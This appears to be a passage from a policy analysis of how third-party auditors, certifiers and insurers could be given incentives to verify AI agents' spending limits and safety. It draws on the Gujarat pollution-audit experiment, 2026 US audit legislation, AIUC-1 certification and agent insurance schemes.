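Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random. A central fund paid the auditor 45,000 rupees per audit, while plants under the old rules reported paying 24,000 on average. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, typically ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

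Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading within the legal limit, and many of these readings were only just within it. The new rules cut the share of false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants made most of the reduction, probably because the regulator saves its harshest penalties for them.

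The new rules seem to have changed how auditors behaved, not just which auditors did the work. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the improvement remained when the researchers compared the same firm's reports under the old and new rules.

The old rules limited an audit team to 15 plants a year and a firm to three years in a row at the same plant. A firm that filed a false report could lose its certification. But the regulator thought the reports were worthless and barely reviewed them. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, less than it cost to take the readings. In the terms used for loss certificates, auditors would lose a lot if exposed, but the exposure probability *q* was close to zero.

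None of the auditors in the experiment posted collateral. An auditor that filed false reports mainly risked losing bonuses and future work.

### What the experiment leaves open

The experiment introduced random assignment of auditors, central payment and repeat readings together, so it can't separate their effects. It added pay for accuracy a year later. Duflo and colleagues have some evidence that this improved reports further, but not from a randomized comparison.

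The researchers' cost estimates suggest that money alone doesn't explain the result. Taking proper readings cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per audit than the usual practice. An auditor who collected the new fee but skipped the readings would have lost at most 17,500 rupees in accuracy pay. On these averages, skipping them was still profitable unless the auditor feared losing later assignments or its certification.

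Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. If auditors earn more but nobody checks them, a plant can still pay for a favourable report. If somebody checks but the plant still chooses, an auditor known for leniency still wins clients. Random assignment also achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of the work. This is plausible, so we shouldn't expect an 80% improvement from a certification scheme that copied only one part.

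Factories in Gujarat had to be audited, but an AI developer can go without a loss certificate. The researchers also assigned the auditors themselves and paid them with money raised for the study. Nobody knows whether a government agency or an industry body would run the draw as honestly, or whether plants would accept a levy to fund it. A pollution reading is also much easier to repeat than an audit of an agent.

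If a repeat audit costs $10,000, repeating the audits behind 20% of loss certificates would add an average of $2,000 per certificate, a tenth of a $20,000 fee. If a repeat catches 90% of false certificates, the chance of catching a false certificate, *q*, would be at least 18%. An established auditor with $200,000 to lose would then expect to lose $36,000 if it skipped tests to save $10,000. A newcomer with $21,500 at risk would expect to lose $3,870, which is less than the $10,000 saved and so too little to deter it.

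### Credit ratings and company accounts

Companies usually pay the agencies that rate their bonds, and Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of how this affects the ratings. Griffin and Tang compared two teams at one agency. The team that monitored existing ratings judged complex packages of debt more accurately than the business-oriented team that issued the ratings, and the gap between them predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared an agency that issuers pay with one that investors pay. The two agencies' ratings of the same company differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

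Fines and reputation didn't prevent these problems. In 2015 the rating agency Standard & Poor's agreed to pay $1.375 billion to settle claims by the US government and several states that it had inflated ratings of mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. The penalty was large, but it came years after the ratings. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had far more to lose than any auditor of AI agents, and it lost nearly all of it in 2002 after the fraud at its client Enron came to light. Andersen's collapse may have made other firms more careful, but the risk of ruin hadn't protected Enron's investors.

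The reforms that followed mostly left the client in charge of hiring. In 2002 the Sarbanes-Oxley Act created a body that decides who may audit American public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. Three former heads of the US securities regulator wanted companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it. In 2008 the rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to collect payment for their ratings up front. That stops an issuer from withholding the fee after a bad rating, but not from hiring a different agency next time. As of 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

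Requiring plants to change auditors regularly might not have achieved much on its own. Gujarat already limited plants to three years with the same auditor, and a plant that has to replace a lenient auditor can look for another lenient one.

This history also weakens the argument that an auditor stays honest to protect its future income, *R*. The argument assumes that clients leave an auditor whose certificates are overturned, but the clients are developers, and one with a faulty spending cap might prefer such an auditor. The auditor risks losing much of *R* only if merchants would refuse its certificates, because developers would then have to go elsewhere. In Gujarat hardly anyone relied on the reports, so auditors had little reputation to lose by being lenient.

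### Audit rules for frontier developers

American rules and proposals from 2026 mostly leave the choice of auditor with the developer.

| Measure | Status | Who chooses the auditor | What independence means | Penalty or reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois law | In force from 2027, audits from 2028 | Developer | No financial interest in each other; fee doesn't depend on the result | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
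| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Bill in the US House | Developer | Same as Illinois | Developer pays up to $1 million per violation per day |
| FRONTIER Act, licensed verifier | Bill in the US House | Developer, from a licensed list | Verifier shows that it is independent of the AI industry | Same fines for the developer; verifier can lose its licence |
| Connecticut pilot | Enacted | Developer, from up to five approved verifiers | State approves the verifiers | Certification helps the developer in court |
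| California's SB 813 | Failed | Developer, from an accredited list | State accredits the verifiers | Shield from liability for the developer |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Not stated | Not defined | None |

Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The requirement covers developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year and make frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose models. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

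Sponsors introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in committee. Developers with at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years and more than $50 million in revenue would need an annual audit of whether they follow their own safety framework. Those with at least $10 billion of spending and more than $5 billion in revenue would also have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether that framework is good enough. The bill would ban linking the auditor's fee to its findings in the compliance audit, but it leaves rules on verifiers' conflicts of interest to later regulations.

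If the bill passes, it may override Illinois's audit rule. The bill would bar states from imposing their own audit duties on developers for catastrophic risks from frontier models, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the Illinois law as one of the bill's targets.

Several of the bill's rules for verifiers would be useful for loss certificates. A verifier has to send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't hide a bad one from the government. The government can also order a further assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings. This resembles the repeat readings in Gujarat, except that the bill sets no minimum number of checks.

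The bill also requires a verifier to report within seven days if it concludes that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds. If a model it approved turns out to be too dangerous, the verifier loses its licence unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and can show that the developer failed to act. This rewards a verifier for promptly reporting a new problem, but doesn't clearly protect one whose earlier work was deficient. A verifier that discovers its own mistake could therefore still lose its licence by admitting it.

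AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* reports that a certificate under Connecticut's pilot would help a company in court without fully protecting it, whereas California's SB 813 would have shielded certified developers from lawsuits over harm. A legal shield makes a certificate more valuable to a developer, who would then be willing to pay more for a false one, unless a court can withdraw the shield when the certificate proves false.

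On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord. It commits the companies to internal controls, an internal team that tests them, an outside auditor and a board committee that receives the reports. The outside auditor can be "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) points out that the accord contains no penalties and leaves open who picks the auditors and what standards they apply.

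Desai (2026) objects in *Schellman CEO* that two companies could both keep this promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire the firm that designed its controls as its auditor, or agree on a scope so narrow that customers mistake a limited finding for a general endorsement. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would gain from stricter standards, but Bound's certificates for a single contract show that the concern about scope is real.

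### Rules that reach individual agents

Almost none of these rules would apply to a company that builds a purchasing agent on a rented model. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* defines a frontier developer as someone who trains or starts to train a frontier model. The FRONTIER Act uses a similar definition, and the harms it covers are much larger than a purchasing agent's typical losses. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. An agent losing $50,000 a day would take about 55 years to lose $1 billion.

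An agent's auditor could still learn some useful things from the audits, such as whether the model's supplier follows its own testing rules, but not whether a particular agent can get around its spending cap.

If the FRONTIER Act passed, states could still regulate agents, because the act preserves their power over companies that deploy and use AI. For now, audits of individual agents are mostly a commercial product. Desai describes a joint offering from the AICPA, the American accountants' association, and AIUC, the company behind the AIUC-1 certificate for agents. It combines an established audit of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its agents. The tests are less frequent than renewals of Bound's C2 certificates, which last 60 days, but the offering covers how an agent behaves as well as what it can spend.

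### The case for licensed private verifiers

Supporters of private verification argue that legislators and regulators understand frontier models less well than the companies that build them, and that detailed rules go out of date quickly. Gillian Hadfield therefore proposed "regulatory markets", in which the government sets goals and licenses private regulators, which developers must hire. The policy writer Dean Ball proposed a version called "private governance", which the nonprofit Fathom turned into model legislation. In *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, King praises the bill for licensing verifiers instead of writing technical standards into law. Fathom also supports the bill and expects a competitive market of verifiers to develop.

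Flexibility matters for agents too. A rule written for chatbots in 2024 would barely have covered an agent that forwards invoices to another agent. Private auditors can add a test as soon as they learn of a new kind of attack.

The argument is weakest where it relies on competition to reward better and cheaper tests. In Gujarat, competition drove the price of an audit below the cost of doing one. AI Frontiers makes a related objection to all the proposals in which developers choose and pay their verifiers, and would require developers to buy liability insurance instead.

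Frontier verifiers would also have very few potential customers. If eight companies met the FRONTIER Act's higher thresholds and four verifiers shared them equally, losing one client would cost a verifier half its income from this work. The risk of losing its other clients would therefore be a weaker reason to stay honest than it is for a firm that audits many ordinary agents.

A licensing body can discourage lenient reports by making them riskier for an auditor than losing a client. But it needs its own evidence that a report was too lenient. Gujarat's old rules showed that the power to revoke a licence deters few auditors if nobody checks their reports.

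Governments could also pay auditors a bounty for the violations they find. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) studies this with a mathematical model of AI companies and private auditors that adapt to each other. It warns that a bounty can backfire, because companies adjust their behaviour to the auditors' efforts and auditors then have little reason to improve their methods. The paper recommends paying auditors unless they miss unsafe behaviour that they should have caught. Accuracy pay in Gujarat was similar in that an auditor earned as much for an accurate report on a clean plant as for one on a dirty plant.

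### Proposals in *Frontier AI Auditing*

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, set out a more detailed plan for audits of the leading AI companies. They want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and they want a waiting period before anyone moves between an auditor and a company it might have audited. They also want standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor. They call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. The 48 authors include employees of AIUC, so some of them have a commercial interest in the growth of auditing.

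The plan would also create an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees American company auditors. The new body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards.

Payment is only one way for a developer to influence an audit. Brundage and colleagues note that companies today can also affect when an assessment takes place, what it covers and whether anyone publishes it. A developer that controls publication can hire three auditors and show merchants only the best report. Bound could prevent this by making developers register each audit before it starts. A merchant who sees one certificate could then also see that two other audits ended without one.

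### Protecting auditors from lawsuits

The FRONTIER Act would protect licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm from models they had assessed. The only exception is for death or serious injury that a verifier caused through wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove with clear and convincing evidence. The bill would prevent a company that lost $2 billion in a cyberattack from suing the verifier if nobody was hurt, even if the verifier had knowingly lied. The bill forbids such lies, but the fines in this part of it apply only to developers. A dishonest verifier would mainly risk losing its licence, although general laws against lying to the government might also apply.

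It is reasonable to give auditors some legal protection, because a small audit firm couldn't pay $2 billion anyway and may refuse to examine dangerous models if one mistake could bankrupt it. Brundage and colleagues support protection only for auditors that follow established best practices, and they warn against leaving a gap in liability. Protection under the FRONTIER Act depends mainly on whether the verifier held a licence at the time, not on how well it did the particular assessment.

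A stake offers a compromise between immunity and unlimited liability. An auditor that puts up $100,000 and faces no other claims can lose no more than that from a mistake, apart from lost business. The victims of a large loss would still need compensation from someone else, but the auditor would risk its money as well as its licence. The FRONTIER Act's immunity wouldn't affect stakes on ordinary loss certificates, because a loss such as $20,000 in gift cards falls far short of a catastrophe under the bill.

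### Grading the auditor's independence

Most of these measures treat an auditor as either independent or not. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose a scale from 0 to 3 for who controls the auditor.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor |
|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review their own work |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation, with the same reporting line |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the developer hires and pays |
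| 3 | A separate organisation that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access |

Bound's auditors and those under the Illinois law would score 2, while those under Gujarat's new rules would come close to 3. The scale has no obvious place for an auditor that the developer pays but someone else selects. The paper tentatively recommends grade 3 for agents whose failure could endanger people and grade 2 for other high-risk agents. It also grades the auditor's technology and evidence, and the lowest of the three grades counts, so a regulator's own auditor can still score 0 if it runs on the same model as the agent.

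Ghanem and Al-Bander assume a reporting rate of 60% for an internal team (grade 1), 90% at grade 2 and 100% at grade 3. Audits under Gujarat's old rules suggest that 90% can be too high. If 29% of all audits falsely reported a reading within the limit, auditors reported at most 71% of violations, and fewer if some plants were clean. The comparison is rough because some of those auditors probably never took the readings, so they had found no violation to report. A merchant who relies on the certificate is equally exposed whether the auditor hides a fault or never looks for one.

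### Ways to appoint an auditor

The methods of appointment differ in what they cost, how well they match auditors to agents and how much they depend on the developer.

| Method | Cost | Expertise | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses and pays | Lowest price, sometimes because auditors skip work | Developer can hire a specialist and keep it | Weak, since the auditor wants the next contract |
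| Random assignment, developer pays | Full price of an audit, plus running the draw | Needs several qualified auditors for each type of agent | Better, if the developer can't reject the auditor or withhold the fee |
| Random assignment, pooled fees | Same, plus managing the fund | Same | Strong, if somebody also checks the work |
| Public body appoints and pays | Taxes or a levy | Officials must be able to recognise good auditors | Strong towards the developer, but depends on the officials |

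Paying auditors from pooled fees and assigning them at random is the arrangement with the best evidence. In Gujarat, the new fee was 88% higher than the usual price, but much of the increase paid for readings that auditors should already have been taking.

Having a government appoint auditors would suit the few companies that train frontier models, where the possible harm is greatest and the government can afford specialists. It is less practical for thousands of purchasing agents whose certificates expire every 60 days. Public control does not guarantee quality either: Gujarat's High Court introduced private audits because the state's own inspections seemed to be failing.

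For loss certificates, a group of merchants or a maker of wallet software could run the pool. Developers would pay in before the draw, and the auditor would serve for a year, or about six C2 certificates, which is long enough to get to know the agent. Since the developer couldn't choose to renew the contract, the auditor couldn't keep a client by being lenient. The next auditor would have had no part in the earlier certificates and could report mistakes in them. By then the first auditor would have most of its stakes back, but the pool could still refuse to give it more work. This would make *R* more reliable, because it would no longer depend on developers punishing an auditor that suits them.

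A flat fee would work less well for agents than it did for factories. An agent with one wallet might take a day to check, while one that manages a company's treasury could take weeks, and an auditor paid the same for both would be tempted to rush the longer job. The pool could set the fee by the number of wallets, tools and connected agents, but a developer might then leave some off its list to save money. Paying the auditor extra for each route to a loss it finds would help, as long as it has to demonstrate the route.

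The developer might also try to cheat in the draw. Suppose it secretly controls one of the 20 auditors in the pool. If it can withdraw and try again for free, it can repeat the draw until its own auditor comes up. If every attempt costs a non-refundable $20,000, it will pay for an average of 19 unwanted draws, or $380,000. That would deter a developer with $40,000 to gain from a false certificate, but not the one with $500,000. A rule against withdrawing after the draw would be better, although a developer that can apply under a new name could evade it.

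Random assignment doesn't prevent bribery once the auditor knows its client, so the pool would still need to repeat some audits. It would also compete with schemes that let developers choose their auditors. A developer with something to hide would go to one of those, and so might an honest developer that wants a specialist or a lower price. The pool would therefore attract enough developers only if merchants or wallet software favored its certificates, for example by letting agents with those certificates make larger purchases.

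## Insurers and underwriters as the party with money at risk

An insurer that has promised to pay for an agent's losses has its own reason to check that the spending cap works. It can test the agent itself or hire an auditor. Suppose, as before, that 20% of untested agents and 5% of carefully tested ones have a faulty cap, and that one faulty cap in ten leads to a $1 million loss. If the insurer pays the whole loss, testing lowers its average claims from $20,000 to $5,000 per agent, so it is worth spending $10,000 per agent on tests.

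This calculation leaves out the exposure probability *q* because nobody has to prove that a certificate was false. A merchant only has to show a loss that the policy covers, and can recover the full amount instead of a $450 reward.

The insurer has less reason to test if its policy covers only part of the loss. With a limit of $100,000, testing saves the insurer an average of $1,500 per agent, so it would rather skip the tests. The tests would still prevent an average of $15,000 of losses, most of which would fall on other people.

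Insurance also changes the incentive to hide a fault. An auditor that discovers its own mistake gets its stake back if nobody else notices in time. An insurer must pay for any loss the fault causes while the policy runs, so it wants the developer to fix the fault. After a loss, though, the insurer gains by finding a reason not to pay. The developer may also hide faults from the insurer to get a lower premium.

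### Financial statement insurance

Joshua Ronen, an accounting professor at New York University, proposed a version of this for company accounts in 2002, after the Enron scandal. A company would buy insurance that compensated its shareholders for losses caused by misstatements in its accounts. The insurer, not the company, would hire and pay the auditor. The company would publish its premium and the amount of cover, so investors would notice if it paid a high premium for very little cover.

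No country appears to have adopted the proposal. One obvious difficulty is that losses can be far larger than an insurer would normally cover for one client. Enron's shareholders, for example, lost tens of billions of dollars. A purchasing agent with a loss limit of $50,000 a day is much easier to insure.

Product testing offers a precedent that did work. Fire insurers backed the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories in 1894, because they paid when faulty electrical equipment burned down a building. Manufacturers now pay for the tests. AI Frontiers argues that this still works because buyers are usually the people a product could hurt, so they demand honest tests. That is less true of AI agents, since a company that buys a purchasing agent may care little if the agent leaks its suppliers' bank details.

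### How AIUC-1 divides the work

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, combines certification and insurance for AI agents. Its standard, AIUC-1, has more than 50 requirements covering security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* describes each party's role, and Sensiba (2026), an accounting firm that audits against the standard, adds detail.

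| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Write the standard | AIUC |
| Accredit the auditors | AIUC |
| Choose the auditor and the agent to certify | Developer |
| Review code, settings and logs, and write the report | Auditor |
| Run the technical tests | AIUC |
| Issue the certificate | AIUC |
| Arrange the insurance | AIUC |

The first authorised auditor was Schellman (2026), whose chief executive objected to vague audit promises in the White House accord. Sensiba received full accreditation in November 2026, after AIUC watched it audit Cresta, which makes customer-service agents. AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter, but the certificate reflects only the annual audit, so a buyer has to ask for the latest quarterly results. Even with quarterly tests, a model update can go untested for almost three months.

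The number of tests varies. According to the accounting firm KPMG (2026), AIUC ran more than 900 on an agent that interviews the firm's employees. Even if the agent had passed 900 independent tests, its failure rate could be as high as 0.33%. A KPMG executive quoted by CFO Dive acknowledged that the certificate doesn't eliminate risk.

The accountants' association AICPA joined the scheme in October 2026. Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that AICPA and AIUC call their joint certification the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI agents. The certification combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, an audit of a company's general controls, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). The partnership should make AIUC-1 more familiar to buyers, but it doesn't by itself make AIUC independent of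 the agents it certifies.

### The ElevenLabs policy

In February 2026, ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, became the first company with insurance based on AIUC-1. AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026) reports that the certification involved more than 5,000 simulated attacks and other difficult situations. If 5,000 representative tests produced no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.06%. ElevenLabs' customers run over three million voice agents, so if each handled one conversation a day, that rate would mean about 1,800 failures a day.

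The policy covers leaked data, unauthorised advice and invented answers that cause financial loss, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026). Clients buy cover for the three to five risks that worry them most. A merchant would therefore need to know which risks a developer had left out.

AIUC's announcement attributes the cover to "leading insurers" without naming them or giving the limit or exclusions. Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million* reports AIUC's claim that its policies cover losses of up to $50 million. FF News' *Armilla AI Raises Lloyd's-Backed Coverage to $25M* (2026) reports that Armilla AI, a rival, offers up to $25 million per organisation with backing from Lloyd's, the London insurance market. A small developer may buy far less cover.

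Some of the most likely shared failures may fall outside such policies. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that insurers exclude risks they can't yet insure, such as failures at the companies that supply the underlying models. The lead author works at AIUC, and the other authors include employees of insurers and AI companies. With this exclusion, a developer that rents its model would have no cover if a faulty update to that model caused its agent to overpay suppliers. The insurer would still need detailed logs to prove that the model caused the loss.

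### Who bears the losses on certified agents

The security researcher Zack Korman has argued that AIUC has a conflict of interest at every step, because it writes the rules, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. AIUC also helps developers fix their agents before it certifies them, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, so AIUC may end up testing fixes it helped make.

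AIUC's founders reply that losses on certified agents would hit AIUC directly. In VentureBeat's *Former Anthropic exec raises $15M to insure AI agents*, its chief executive, Rune Kvist, said that insurers have a reason to tell the truth about risk, because a competitor will sell cheaper cover if they overstate it and they will pay the claims if they understate it. But Kvist also said that big insurers' balance sheets would back the policies. TBPN Digest confirms that traditional insurers held the risk as of February 2026.

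The founders' reply therefore gives good reason to trust those insurers, but less reason to trust AIUC. If AIUC earned a 15% commission on a $50,000 premium, insuring a doubtful agent would bring it $7,500, and a $1 million claim would cost it nothing directly. It could lose future business if its insurers grew tired of paying claims, so it is in roughly the same position as an auditor with a reputation to protect but no stake in the losses.

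AIUC may share some losses under terms it hasn't published. Kvist expects AIUC to lose money at first while it collects data, but that could just mean its costs will exceed its income. AIUC could show that it shares losses by publicly agreeing to pay a fixed share of every claim. At 10%, a $1 million claim would cost it $100,000, about 67 times the $1,500 that Bound's auditor would forfeit.

The insurers have strong reason to check AIUC's work, and the price and availability of AIUC's cover depend on the audit results, according to Insurance Journal (2025). An insurer could bring the scheme much closer to Ronen's by choosing the auditor and having another firm repeat some of AIUC's tests.

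### The Agentic Risk Standard

*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) applies insurance to single transactions. In its example, a user asks an agent to change $10 into Canadian dollars. The paper's Agentic Risk Standard sets rules for holding and releasing money while an agent does a job. Under the standard, an underwriter assesses the risk and pays for covered losses.

| Step | What happens | Example |
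|---|---|---|
| Agreement | User and developer sign the terms, including how to judge success | Exchange $10 by a deadline |
| Escrow | User locks away the fee | $2 |
| Assessment | Underwriter rejects the job or sets its terms | Premium $0.20, collateral $1 |
| Acceptance | User pays the premium and developer deposits the collateral | $0.20 and $1 |
| Release | Agent receives the money for the job | $10 |
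| Evaluation | An evaluator compares the bank receipt with the agreement | Fee goes to the developer or back to the user |
| Claim | Underwriter pays for a covered loss, up to the policy's limit | Up to $10 |

If the whole $10 is lost and the policy covers the loss, the developer forfeits its $1 and the underwriter pays the other $9. At a premium of $0.20, the underwriter breaks even if one job in 45 fails this way.

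If the user won't pay the premium or the developer won't post collateral, the user can cancel the job or accept the entire risk. For jobs that don't put the user's money at risk, such as writing a report, the standard uses only the escrow.

The standard also gives the underwriter a say in releasing the money. When a user's AI assistant arranges the job, the assistant has to approve the release together with either the user or the underwriter. Letting the underwriter approve in the user's place is reasonable when it will pay for most of the loss, but less reasonable when the policy's limit is too low to cover much of it.

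The standard avoids disputes over what an auditor knew months earlier, but someone still has to judge the result, and the rules leave open who that evaluator should be. An evaluator chosen by the underwriter might be too quick to reject claims, and one chosen by the developer might pass bad work to release the fee.

### What the simulation found

Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 independent jobs. The median job put about $55 of the user's money at risk and the average one about $112. The average chance of failure was 15%, and a failure lost the whole sum. If *M* is the amount at risk, *D* the collateral and *p̂* the underwriter's estimate of the chance of failure, the premium is

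*p̂*(*M* − *D*)(1 + *λ*)

where *λ* is the underwriter's margin for costs and profit. Riskier jobs require more collateral, up to nearly the whole of *M*. Users buy cover if they expect to lose more than the premium without it. They estimate this from 100 past jobs, with some random error. The chance that a developer posts the collateral falls from 90% when it is negligible to 10% when it equals *M*. If the developer refuses, half of users cancel and the rest go ahead without cover.

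With accurate estimates and no margin, users took cover for 44.6% of jobs and their losses fell by 61%. With a margin of 100%, they took cover for only 12.6% of jobs and their losses fell by 24%. The underwriter finished $1,412 in debt without a margin, but $3,419 ahead with a margin of 10%.

The premium without a margin is set to break even on average, and the $1,412 debt is about 0.25% of the roughly $560,000 at risk across all jobs, so the debt could be bad luck in a single run. Hua and colleagues conclude instead that the premium was too low to cover large losses. Either way, an underwriter needs a margin to cover its running costs and survive bad luck.

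Underestimating risk did far more damage. When the underwriter missed every risky job, it charged almost nothing, users took cover for 82% of jobs, and the underwriter ended $67,483 in debt. Users' losses in the simulation were up to 91% lower when risk was underestimated, but only because it kept paying claims after the underwriter had run out of money. A real underwriter would have left some of those users unpaid.

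Overestimating risk kept the underwriter safer but prevented many transactions. Users' losses fell by about 53%. The paper gives inconsistent figures for the reduction in failures. It gives about 19%, with accurate estimates, as the highest, but then reports 40–42% when the underwriter overestimates risk. The larger figure is plausible but not very impressive, because if the underwriter demands full collateral, 90% of developers refuse and half of their users cancel, so 45% of jobs never happen, including many that would have succeeded.

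The results also depend on how collateral increases with risk. Across the schedules tested, users' losses fell by 16% to 44%, and a moderate schedule reduced them most. Requiring collateral at low levels of risk and raising it gradually prevented about 31% of failures, compared with only 7% when collateral was not required until risk was high and then rose sharply. The underwriter's final balance ranged from $1,405 to $11,166.

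Hua and colleagues did not base these numbers on real markets, so the numbers show the trade-offs more than the likely results. They also assumed that the evaluator never makes a mistake and that jobs fail independently of each other.

### Compulsory liability insurance

Developers may not buy enough insurance voluntarily, because a company with only $100,000 gains little from insuring against a $1 million claim it couldn't pay anyway. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposes in AI Frontiers that companies building frontier models be required to insure against harm to others. Insured developers could still be sued. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay claims. Insurers would assess developers, set conditions and adjust premiums when a company trained a new frontier model or released one for anyone to download.

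Under an insurance requirement, the government would need to understand insurers' finances rather than AI models, which is an advantage over licensing expert verifiers. The requirement could also apply to purchasing agents, with minimum coverage based on their loss limits. Texas's insurance requirement for drilling firms reduced environmental damage, which is encouraging evidence for this approach.

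Making insurance compulsory also gives insurers the power to stop an activity. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says that oil tankers need liability insurance to dock at nearly all major oil terminals. When tankers carrying Iranian oil couldn't get it, Iran's exports fell sharply. If insurers misjudged the risks of AI agents, compulsory insurance could shut out safe agents too.

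Insurers will probably misjudge the risks of AI agents at first because they have little loss history. As of March 2026, over 90% of their exposure to agents was in older policies that don't mention AI, according to Trout and colleagues. Companies also pay for many small losses themselves, so insurers may never hear of them, as AIUC co-founder Rajiv Dattani said in *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution. The podcast's host has invested in AIUC. Even good records go out of date quickly, because the length of tasks agents can complete alone is doubling about every four months, according to Trout and colleagues. They recommend using test results to set prices.

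Weil replies that insurers covered satellite launches and nuclear reactors before they had a history of losses. They can charge more when they are unsure, which gives developers a reason to make their systems easier to assess. This works if insurers know roughly how wrong they might be. Tests of agents can be off by a large factor, so an insurer that relies on them should also keep its coverage limits low.

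A larger problem is that many agents can fail together. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 agents for $50,000 each, and each has a 1% chance of a full claim in a year. The insurer expects to pay $500,000 a year. If the claims are independent, the total is at or below $1 million in more than 99.8% of years. If they all come from one model fault that occurs on average once a century, the insurer still expects to pay $500,000 a year, but it owes $50 million in the year the fault occurs.

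Some losses would be too large for any private insurance to cover. Trout and colleagues estimate that private insurers could, with difficulty, cover catastrophes costing in the low tens of billions of dollars. An insurer has little reason to assess the risk of larger ones carefully, because they would bankrupt it however careful it had been. Weil would therefore require insurers to publish their assessments and would hold insurers liable for false ones. For the largest losses, Weil suggests making all frontier developers share the cost of a catastrophe that any of them causes, with the government covering part of the rest.

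### Catastrophe bonds for AI

Catastrophe bonds could bring in money from investors who aren't insurers. Investors would put, say, $100 million into an account for three years. If a specified AI disaster occurred, the money would go to the victims or their insurer. Otherwise the investors would get it back with interest. If they thought the chance of losing everything was 2% a year, they would want at least two percentage points more interest than on a safe loan.

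Trout and colleagues list catastrophe bonds among the options for covering catastrophes, alongside government support and a mutual insurer owned by AI developers. Kvist expects such bonds to emerge. The money is set aside at the start, so payment doesn't depend on anyone staying solvent, as an insurer's promise does. Existing bonds for natural disasters often pay out when a measurement, such as wind speed, crosses a threshold, which avoids long arguments over losses.

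AI has no obvious equivalent of wind speed as a trigger for a bond. A bond that paid out when a major model was offline for 24 hours would pay nothing if the model stayed online and sent a million wrong payments. If a developer wrote its own definition of a disaster and made it too narrow, investors would have no reason to demand more interest, because they lose money when the definition is too broad. Someone else would need to object to narrow definitions on the victims' behalf.

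Investors also can't test an agent themselves, so they would rely on auditors. If the developer chose and paid those auditors, the bond would have the same problem as a certificate in which the auditor has no stake. The outside investors in Sherlock's pool were in a similar position when they lost money on a flaw that Sherlock missed.

### Who pays for a $1 million loss

Suppose an agent with a $50,000 daily limit pays a fake supplier that amount every day for 20 days, and merchants, not the agent's owner, bear the $1 million loss. The developer has a $150,000 reserve and an insurance policy that pays up to $500,000 above the first $150,000. The certificate may be true, because the agent never exceeded its daily limit, or it may be false for some other reason.

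| Source of money | Who pays | If the certificate was true | If someone proves it false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve | Developer | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Insurance | Insurer | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Stake of $1,500 | Auditor | $0 | At most $750 |
| Still unpaid | Developer's other assets, or the merchants | $350,000 | At least $349,250 |

The auditor's stake makes almost no difference to the merchants, even if half of it goes to them. Without insurance, they would have to recover about $850,000 from the developer, which may not have it.

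The insurer's share depends on how the policy counts claims. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, lawyers at Slaughter and May, warn that repeated AI errors could count as one claim or as many. If the 20 payments count as one claim, the insurer pays $500,000. If they count as 20 claims of $50,000, each is below the $150,000 threshold and the insurer pays nothing. A certificate that mentions insurance should therefore state the policy's limit, its exclusions and how it treats repeated errors.

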